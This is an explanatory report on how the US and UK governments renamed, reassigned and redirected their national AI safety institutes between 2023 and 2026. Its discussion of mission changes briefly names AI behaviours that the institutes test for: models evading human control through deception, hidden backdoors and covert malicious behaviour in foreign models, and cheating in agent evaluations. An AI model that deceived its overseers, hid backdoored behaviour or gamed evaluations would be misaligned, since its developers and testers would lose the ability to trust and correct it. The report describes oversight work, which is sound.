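# How governments redirect national AI safety institutes and standards bodies

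## What are national AI safety institutes and standards bodies, and who can give them orders?

A national AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and works on better testing methods. A standards body writes agreed technical definitions, measurements and practices, usually voluntary, which firms and regulators adopt. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023, the British one inside a ministry and the American one inside the country's main standards body. Both institutes answer to politicians, who have since renamed them and changed their tasks.

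Redirection is a change in a body's mission, vocabulary, leadership or research that comes from the government above it rather than from its own technical judgement. Calling a change a redirection does not imply that it was right or wrong, since voters elect governments partly to tell agencies what to work on.

### Testing without the power to forbid

The American standards body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce founded in 1901. It keeps the official US time with atomic clocks, and The National credits it with setting American standards for data encryption, mobile phones and the internet. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, is voluntary, meaning that no law requires companies to follow it. Companies follow voluntary standards when customers ask for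 them or when using them saves the work of inventing their own methods. Such a standard becomes an obligation only if a legislature, a regulator or a buyer writes it into a rule or a contract.

AI safety institutes also run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers might, for example, try to get a model to help with a chemical weapon, or see whether it can break into a computer network. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden issued that October, shows which abilities worried officials at the time. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that could easily be modified to perform them well. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software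 flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

An AI safety institute lacks a regulator's power. The Associated Press drew the contrast with car safety in a report of 8 November 2026, which La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards. An AI safety institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. If the tests go badly, the institute can tell the developer, the minister and perhaps the public, but it cannot stop the release. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute's official page under its newest name, still listed "voluntary agreements" with developers and help with "voluntary standards" among the institute's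 tasks.

A British case from September 2026 shows how voluntary cooperation works in practice. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a government spokesperson replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, rival OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. In the words LBC printed, the spokesperson did not claim that the institute had any right to see the Anthropic model.

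Some people want the institutes to have more authority. Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not yet introduced a bill and proposed the UK institute as the future regulator. In the United States, Brad Carson, who heads an advocacy group, welcomed the remaking of the US institute in 2025 but said lawmakers still had to give it "sufficient resources and authority" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

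The ministries that oversee the institutes do have the power to compel companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The newspaper does not connect the restrictions with the institute's tests. Still, a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model knows that the institute answers to the department, so testing that is legally voluntary is probably less voluntary in practice.

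The institutes cannot order a company to do anything, so their influence depends on what they measure and whether people believe the results. It therefore matters who chooses the risks they test for and who decides which findings they publish.

### How the American institute began

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. The first of its eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, and it called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems before they are used. Much of the technical work fell to NIST. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists the agency's duties, which include writing generative AI companions to its AI Risk Management Framework and its guidance on secure software. (Generative AI systems produce text, images and the like.) NIST also had to start an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating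 AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm. Brownstein's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a law firm's chart of the order, gives the deadline for this work as 270 days.

The US AI Safety Institute was the new unit for testing and guidelines. Its first stated mission was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI systems. NIST also assembled a consortium of companies, universities and civil society organisations to work on AI measurement. The consortium opened in 2024 with about 200 partners. An organisation joins by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that sets out what it and NIST will do together.

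Federal law includes statutes on NIST and a definition of artificial intelligence, but Congress passed no statute to found the institute. It existed because the president wanted the work done and the Commerce Department chose to organise it this way. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records in a note to the code. The institute outlived the order, so its existence had not depended on that document, but no law fixed what work it had to continue.

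The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first agreements with AI companies, separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also work with the companies on research into evaluating capabilities and reducing risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to them in collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST presented the agreements as building on Biden's order and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to his administration.

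A later government reopened such terms. The institute's newer agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, build on earlier ones that the parties had renegotiated to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### How the British institute began

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed his order. He launched it a week later at Bletchley Park, on the second day of the first global summit on AI safety. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee, technology secretary Michelle Donelan described the change as a move to a more permanent structure. She said the institute's mission was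 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's safety research and evaluations moved to the institute. Its work on finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as policy work. The scientists who tested AI were therefore separate from the officials who promoted it, although both groups reported to the same minister.

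The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was a command paper, which is a document that a minister presents to Parliament. No act of Parliament set the institute up. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as part of DSIT, with two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations.

The UK AI Safety Institute's first understanding with AI companies came from the Bletchley summit, where governments and the developers of frontier models (the most capable general models at the time) agreed to collaborate on safety testing. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as Britain's contribution. The agreement was formally looser than the American memoranda of the following summer, but it was enough for the institute to begin testing advanced systems for harmful capabilities before deployment,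 as it announced in a 2024 progress report.

The names have changed since then, and the name in use often gives away the date of a document:

- **United States:** AI Safety Institute (2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (autumn 2026).
- **United Kingdom:** AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (14 February 2025).

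### Who gives the orders

In the United States, the president formally directs the Secretary of Commerce (Howard Lutnick in autumn 2026), who directs the head of NIST, who in turn directs the head of the institute. In November 2026, Arvind Raman was both head of NIST and acting director of the institute. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March show the institute alongside the Information Technology Laboratory, the agency's older computing unit.

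The institute has no statute of its own that could guarantee strong independence, for example by giving its director a fixed term or limiting the legal grounds for dismissal. The Associated Press therefore overstates the institute's protection by calling it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department.

News reports in autumn 2026 described a second reporting line, from the institute to the White House. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior institute officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the institute. A White House official cited coordination problems with the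 Commerce Department. Four weeks later the Associated Press story, carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), described a request that institute officials report "informally" to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials, and neither makes clear how firm the arrangement is or whose instruction prevails if Lutnick and the White House disagree.

Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. On 4 October 2026 he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head it, according to The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so Clayton presumably cannot give the institute orders himself. He can ask the president to give Lutnick an order, which may have the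 same effect.

Until July 2026, orders to Britain's institute passed from the prime minister through the technology secretary and DSIT. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister who took office on 20 July, then broke up DSIT. The government assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to its 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

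The institute's people also have direct access to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. He had the letter published the next day, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

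Both institutes moved closer to the head of government in 2026. Burnham's government announced its change in a public fact sheet, whereas anonymous officials disclosed the American arrangement.

### The means of redirection

A government has at least eight ways to redirect a body of this kind, and it can use several at once.

| Means | Definition |
|---|---|
| Order or ministerial statement | A president, prime minister or minister sets the body's tasks in an order, a plan or a speech. |
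| Renaming | The government changes the body's name and so the public description of its purpose. |
| Appointment and removal | The government chooses the body's leaders and dismisses them. |
| Budget and staffing | The government or legislature adds or cuts money and posts. |
| Contract terms | Officials write the government's priorities into agreements with companies and research partners. |
| Reporting line | The government changes which office the body's staff answer to. |
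| Control of publication | Officials above the body decide whether, when and in what form its findings appear. |
| Giving the job to another agency | The government hands the body's task, or part of it, to a different office. |

Of these, only the budget routinely goes before a legislature. A minister can mostly do the rest alone, and sometimes very quickly. Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, gave the UK institute its present name during a speech. A new name is public, but a changed reporting line or a decision to withhold a finding may stay hidden until someone leaks it or notices that the reports have stopped. The public record therefore probably covers name changes more fully than changes to the research.

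## Were these bodies under political pressure before 2025?

In the best-documented clash between American politicians and government testers, the Commerce Secretary removed the head of the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, in spring 1953 in a dispute over tests of a salt additive for car batteries. The US AI Safety Institute faced milder pressure in its first year. Members of Congress questioned its research funding, some NIST staff reportedly objected to one of its leaders, and Republican politicians attacked the executive order behind its work as partisan.

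### The battery additive affair of 1953

Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling a powder called Battery AD-X2 in the late 1940s. Car batteries of the time often failed because hard crystals of lead sulphate built up on their plates, and Ritchie claimed that his powder made batteries last longer. It was a mixture of sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate, better known as Glauber's salt and Epsom salt. According to the historian of science Martin (2025), the bureau had tested such additives since the early 1920s and first condemned them in 1925, more than 20 years before Ritchie began selling his. Martin adds that it sent a four-page warning to anyone who enquired.

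The bureau tested individual commercial products only in unusual cases, such as when another agency requested it, and at first it refused Ritchie's request to make an exception for AD-X2. Schooley writes in *Allen V. Astin*, an account on NIST's website, that Ritchie then turned to satisfied customers, a friendly chemistry professor and Senator William Knowland, and that Knowland wrote to the bureau in December 1948. By early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about the additive, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024).

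Every test went against Ritchie. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, formally asked for one in early 1950, and that August the bureau stated publicly that AD-X2 did not work. In May 1952 the bureau's director, Allen Astin, personally supervised another test, using a procedure that Ritchie had said was sure to reveal the product's merits. Again the additive had no effect. The bureau's scientists thought customers believed otherwise because the instructions told them to clean the battery posts, top up and stir the fluid, and recharge slowly, all of which can revive a weak battery without any powder.

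Ritchie also hired Harold Weber, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran tests with much weaker acid than a real battery contains. He found small differences, such as treated batteries staying cooler while charging. Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025) reports that Weber thought these differences probably did not matter for a battery's performance or life. Ritchie still leaked the findings to his allies in Congress as proof that the bureau had bungled its work.

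In February 1953 the Post Office relied on the bureau's tests to issue a fraud order, which stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, President Dwight Eisenhower's new Commerce Secretary, successfully pressed the postmaster general to suspend the order. Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Eisenhower had promised during his campaign to reduce government interference with small businessmen. Martin writes in *Acid Test*, a longer scholarly article on the affair, that Weeks saw the bureau's verdict as an attack on small business and wanted friendlier leadership at the bureau.

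On 24 March the Commerce Department asked Astin to resign, and he did at once. Weeks defended the removal by saying the bureau had "not been sufficiently objective" because it had ignored "the play of the market place". He also called the bureau "my responsibility as long as I hold the office I have", in effect claiming that a new secretary may choose his own agency heads. According to Schooley, the department saw nothing unusual in the change, since agency heads normally leave with the old administration. The bureau's director, however, had traditionally been an exception. Weeks's opponents would have found it much harder to call the removal interference if he had relied only on his authority as secretary, but he also cited the battery tests, making it public that Astin had lost his job over a result.

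The protest began within days. Enrico Fermi, the president of the American Physical Society, disliked politics but agreed to sound out his colleagues. Dozens of scientific organisations then condemned the dismissal, and their members sent Weeks and Eisenhower a large number of letters. The columnist Drew Pearson attacked it in some 300 newspapers. Nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. Distillations puts that at more than a tenth of its workforce, at a time when the bureau was doing a great deal of testing for the military. The bureau's visiting committee, which Congress had set up to oversee it, demanded Astin's reinstatement.

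Weeks relented on 17 April and let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the bureau. Histories give different reasons, which could both be true. Schooley credits the visiting committee's demand, while Distillations reports that Eisenhower ordered Weeks to back down.

Astin did less well when he had to argue the science in public. At Senate hearings in June, the committee's Republican chairman, Edward Thye, repeatedly argued that experienced businessmen kept buying AD-X2 and could not all be fools. Astin replied that laboratory tests were more practical than road tests because they allowed accurate comparison between treated and untreated batteries, while road tests added variables that were hard to control. He would not guess why customers were satisfied, since finding out would have required market research outside the bureau's remit. The committee concluded that it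 was still an open question whether AD-X2 worked.

On 21 August Weeks announced that Astin would remain as director, a post he held until 1969. The Academy published its reports in October, after the struggle over Astin's job had ended. They concluded that the bureau had tested AD-X2 soundly and had behaved as a public laboratory should. Weeks may have received private advice earlier. Schooley thinks a review panel under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, helped change his mind.

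Ritchie gained something too, because the Post Office withdrew the fraud order for good at about the time that Weeks confirmed Astin. Its officials said they could not prove that Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone, and they cited the Senate committee's view that the science was unsettled. The bureau kept its director and its finding, but the government dropped the only action it had based on that finding. Any body that can test but not forbid is vulnerable in this way, because politicians who cannot change its results can still pressure the office that would act on them. In 1953 that worked better than dismissing the director.

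Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory that did not depend on the strength of the scientists' factual claims, and the order of events supports this. The scientists had advantages that others in their position may lack. The dismissal made the front pages, a minister tied it to a particular test, and the military could not easily spare the staff. Astin's manner also helped. His predecessor, Edward Condon, had no comparable campaign to keep him in his post, and resigned in August 1951 after the House Un-American Activities Committee attacked him over his politics. The committee never produced evidence of wrongdoing, but its attack on Condon's loyalties was more effective than the later attack on the laboratory's results.

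### The House letter on research funding

The dispute over NIST's new AI Safety Institute began with the institute's plan to fund AI safety research by outside groups. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three Republicans and three Democrats, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the plan. The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, led the group.

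The lawmakers who signed the letter doubted the quality of research in AI safety, the field NIST was about to fund. They described its findings as "often self-referential" and lacking the revision that follows expert criticism, and they saw "significant disagreement" over the field's scope and definitions. They warned that good evaluation methods could take years to develop, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. They asked NIST to award money transparently, hold recipients to the usual standards of federal research, and brief them on the process. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) adds that they worried about research conducted behind corporate secrecy.

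The lawmakers did not name the intended recipient, but Politico identified it in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* as the RAND Corporation, an influential think tank whose senior staff had contributed heavily to Biden's AI order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give priority to preventing catastrophes from AI. Critics told Politico that these members exaggerate speculative risks and draw attention away from harms AI already causes.

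The procedural complaint is better sourced than the claim that RAND was one of the groups. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for Lucas, said NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that they intended to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice, then did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The claim about RAND comes from two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny it, and RAND did not respond. A footnote in the lawmakers' letter gives it some support by listing a RAND report on AI and biological risk as an example of work without academic peer review.

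NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". It would not say whether its staff had mentioned RAND to the committee, and it asserted its scientific independence in general terms. A second spokesperson said NIST would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a Wired story reproduced in AIPressRoom's *America’s Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*. If Vaughan's account is right, NIST had moved within six weeks from planning awards without a competition to considering one. It may have intended to hold a competition all along, but the letter more likely prompted the change.

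The signatories questioned NIST's grants but were not trying to close the institute. In February 2024 three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Lofgren, joined a request for an extra $10 million to establish it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had asked for the same sum in January (Nextgov, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024). The criticism was hard to ignore because NIST was short of money and some of its critics were also arguing for its budget.

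The letter still extended to scientific judgement. The lawmakers demanded open competition, which could apply to any field, but they also gave a view on whether AI safety research was good science. They left the choice of projects to NIST, and they wrote on the record, so other people could check their reasons.

### The reported revolt over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 the objections seemed to come from inside NIST. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had tested whether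 OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and operate on its own.

He had also said publicly that AI systems might take over, and put a "10–20 percent chance" on an outcome in which people die. VentureBeat's sources said employees feared that his links with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the far future) would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source claimed officials had rushed him through the hiring process. The choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

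All of this comes from "at least two" people whom VentureBeat did not name. It said they had direct knowledge of the situation, but not whether they worked at NIST or how many staff had threatened to leave. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied by publication.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only expert who spoke under his own name, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required. He also sympathised with the scientists' unease, saying that NIST was used to "highly grounded" measurement and was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He thought the order's tight deadlines made the fast hiring necessary.

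Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April, and Locascio said she was "very pleased" to welcome the new leadership team, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Neither Raimondo nor Locascio addressed the reported revolt in that announcement. Ars Technica, in an article that NewsBlur reproduces, noted that the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. Ars Technica also found no public announcement from any NIST employee thinking of leaving.

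The unease may well have been real, since Kaushik found it easy to believe, but the public evidence does not establish a revolt. In 1953, by contrast, Astin's staff protested openly, in numbers that a newspaper could print, and they were defending a man who had already lost his job. Raimondo had little reason to change course over anonymous complaints about a man who had not yet started. The episode suggests that a minister can shape a technical body most easily through hiring, because at that stage there are no suppressed findings for anyone to point to.

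### Had the original order already politicised NIST?

Some of Christiano's critics thought the problem went beyond him. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that the "underlying problem" was that Biden's order had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios". She wanted the focus to be on what people do with AI. Republicans also blamed the order, but for different reasons.

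Some of their objections were constitutional. At a House hearing on 21 March 2024, the Republican chairwoman Nancy Mace attacked Biden for using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make AI developers report to the government (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Adam Thierer, a witness from a free-market think tank, called the order "a clear example of executive overreach" (R Street Institute, *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*). Huddleston's testimony for the libertarian Cato Institute, *White House Overreach on AI*, raised concerns about the separation of powers. These arguments apply mainly to the compulsory reports and are weaker against NIST's voluntary guidance.

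Other Republicans objected to what they took to be the order's political content. Senator Ted Cruz described NIST's AI safety standards as an attempt to control speech through "woke" requirements, according to the Benton Institute's *Trump plans to dismantle Biden AI safeguards after victory*. The Republican platform of July 2024 accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI and promised development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump had complained of censorship in December 2023, though Columbia Journalism Review's *From mitigating risks to ensuring industry leadership* describes it as unclear which part of the order he meant.

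These critics could point to Biden's order, which included equity and civil rights among its aims. Vice-President Kamala Harris, who announced the institute in November 2023, argued on the same trip that deepfakes and disinformation are "existential" for the people they target, as Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024) recalls. J. D. Vance, Trump's running mate, thought one of the biggest risks of AI was political bias against conservatives. Harris, Vance and Bender would each have given a testing institute a different list of things to measure. Researchers can measure how often a model produces disinformation or helps with a weapon, but those measurements cannot determine which problem should get the next year's budget.

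The reply to the Republican charge is that NIST's work on AI had support in both parties before Biden signed his executive order. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop what became the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the framework nine months before the order, which built on it. The three Republicans who signed the December 2023 letter cited the 2020 act as evidence of their committee's long support for NIST's work on trustworthy AI.

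Republicans had even defended NIST against Biden's White House. While NIST was still preparing the framework, Lucas and another Republican committee chairman, James Comer, complained that the administration's "AI Bill of Rights" conflicted with it, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts*. They treated NIST as the technical authority and blamed the White House for the confusion.

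This reply holds for the framework but only partly for the institute. The 2020 act gave NIST a mandate to work on trustworthy AI, but Biden's administration chose to build a new unit around the dangers of the most advanced models. To that extent the original mission was political, as any mission from an elected government is. Still, Cruz and the platform's drafters objected to the institute's assignment, whereas the scientists in 1953 objected that Weeks had punished a director over a result.

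Hearings and party platforms could not change that assignment while Biden was in office, but a new president could. Congressional leaders announced up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024, but its supporters in both parties had no statute to rely on when the next administration gave it new instructions.

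## What has the US institute been told to do since January 2025?

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has kept the US institute testing AI models, but it has dropped safety as the stated purpose and added work on foreign AI systems and foreign regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out this mission on 3 June 2025, and NIST was still publishing it almost word for word in November 2026. By then Trump had put security agencies in charge of the main new testing programme. The institute also seems to have had little influence on the government's most drastic decision about an AI model.

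### The orders of January 2025

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

Trump gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

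In this order, Trump did not mention the institute, end its tests or ask for new ones. Its staff could learn that their goal was now American dominance, but not whether testing American models for dangerous abilities helped or hindered it. Officials could keep the tests if they thought testing made customers trust American products, or cancel them if they thought it slowed companies down. More than four months passed before the government publicly answered the question.

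### The mission of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the AI Safety Institute's tests when he turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which made the change, lists six duties for the center. It also quotes Lutnick complaining angrily of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had no power to limit anyone, so his complaint fits Biden's compulsory reporting rules better.

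The institute's founding mission was much shorter than its current one. MeriTalk, a trade publication, summarizes it as leading US efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. The older column of the table therefore draws on Biden's order and the institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Subject | Founding mission, 2023–24 | Mission of June 2025 | Change |
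|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety; lead US work on safety and trust | Be industry's main government contact for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | "Safety" and "trust" gone; service to industry new |
| Testing American models | Voluntary agreements giving access before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Much the same in other words |
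| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Overlapping; nuclear and radiological weapons and loss of control no longer named |
| Guidance | Guidelines for testing and safety | Guidelines for measuring and improving security; help with voluntary standards | Similar, with security in place of safety |
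| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Assess adversaries' systems, their adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | New |
| Foreign governments | Work with the British institute on safety improvements | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure US dominance of standards | New; allied institutes no longer named |

The founding text is short and leaves many things out, so a gap in the older column is weak evidence that the institute had no interest in a subject. The 2025 additions are stronger evidence because Lutnick's department chose to write them down.

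Lutnick's department did not define "demonstrable risks". The phrase could cover only harms that testers can already produce, which would rule out much research on how future systems might escape human control, or it could cover any risk for which someone can design a convincing test. In November 2026, NIST was featuring a research post on the institute's page about cheating in evaluations of AI agents, a subject beyond the three named examples, so the institute seems to have kept some freedom here. The preference for demonstrable risks was not unique to the Trump administration, since the House members of both parties who wrote to NIST in 2023 had also doubted that AI safety research rested on solid findings.

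The treatment of deception changed more clearly. Biden's order described it as a danger of any sufficiently capable model, but the 2025 list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in the duty concerning adversaries' AI systems. The institute could still look for it in American models, because the list's introduction mentions threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", but no specific duty required it to.

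Of the six duties, only resisting foreign regulation is advocacy. An office that tests American models and also argues abroad against regulating them has a reason to want good test results. If its staff found a serious flaw in an American model, a European regulator could cite the finding to argue for regulation. Nothing in the June 2025 text suggests that staff should distort results, but the founding mission did not contain this conflict of interest.

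A week after the announcement, NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that the institute would stay within the agency and work with other Commerce bureaus. The Commerce Department had named the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, as one of them, a link that became important a year later.

### Continuation or change?

Two early commentators disagreed about the June 2025 statement. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Paulo Carvao, writing at Harvard, argued that the renaming marked "a deeper change in national priorities". He described a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to a vision that put "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" (Carvao, 2025).

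Carson's reading fits the testing of American models, which may have changed little for Anthropic's engineers under the new mission. Companies still give the institute access voluntarily, and the testing still focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes a year of testing that began as consultation and became an ongoing partnership, with government teams given access to models at various stages of development.

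Carvao is right about the purpose of the work and about its new foreign half. But "above all" overstates the case, because five of the six duties concern measurement, security or evaluation methods, and none is to help companies release models faster. His point about accountability is stronger, since none of the six duties includes publishing test results. Carson also had a reason to stress what had survived. His group wanted Congress to give the institute more money and authority, and lawmakers of the president's party would find it easier to fund the institute if they saw it as Trump's rather than Biden's.

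Both men judged a list of duties weeks after it appeared, when neither could know whether the rest of the government would use the institute's work.

### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump had ordered in January came out in July 2025 as the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), and it turned some of Lutnick's general duties into assignments. (Its instruction to revise the AI Risk Management Framework went to NIST as a whole.)

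One assignment required the institute to study frontier models from China for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Lutnick had already mentioned foreign influence, but testers now had to judge a model's answers on political subjects as well as its security. The White House planned no equivalent test of American models. Instead, it proposed federal purchasing rules that would limit the government to developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The different treatment has a practical justification, since a federal office that graded the politics of American products would invite the same accusation of censorship that Lutnick had made in June.

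The institute was also told to help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, together with the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and two White House offices. This moved it some way from a standards body's usual work, which relies on methods and results that outsiders can inspect.

The plan also kept the older testing work. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan called for the institute to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models in partnership with their developers, and to help bring AI into the standards and practices of cyber incident response teams. Other tasks included evaluation guidelines for federal agencies and technical standards for high-security data centres.

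Kratsios and his two co-signatories described the risks more broadly than Lutnick had seven weeks earlier. They wanted the government to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which is hard to reconcile with a focus on demonstrable ones. They also proposed federal investment in research on controlling AI systems, so control remained a concern in government policy even though it was missing from the institute's list.

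The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the institute's evaluations could lead other agencies to write regulations. The administration had asked for these evaluations even though it opposed "onerous regulation".

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026, counted model evaluation among the areas of real progress. The institute had assessed several Chinese models, one of them jointly with its British counterpart, so the two had continued to work together after cooperation with the British was dropped from the US institute's mission. But the audit found no public record of how agencies used the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

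### The June 2026 order on testing before release

In spring 2026 the institute looked well placed for a larger role. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the institute had seemed likely to shift from safety to acceleration under Trump, but had kept testing and had just expanded its agreements with developers. Soon afterwards, officials told the institute to take down the announcement of those agreements while the White House worked out a new executive order, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

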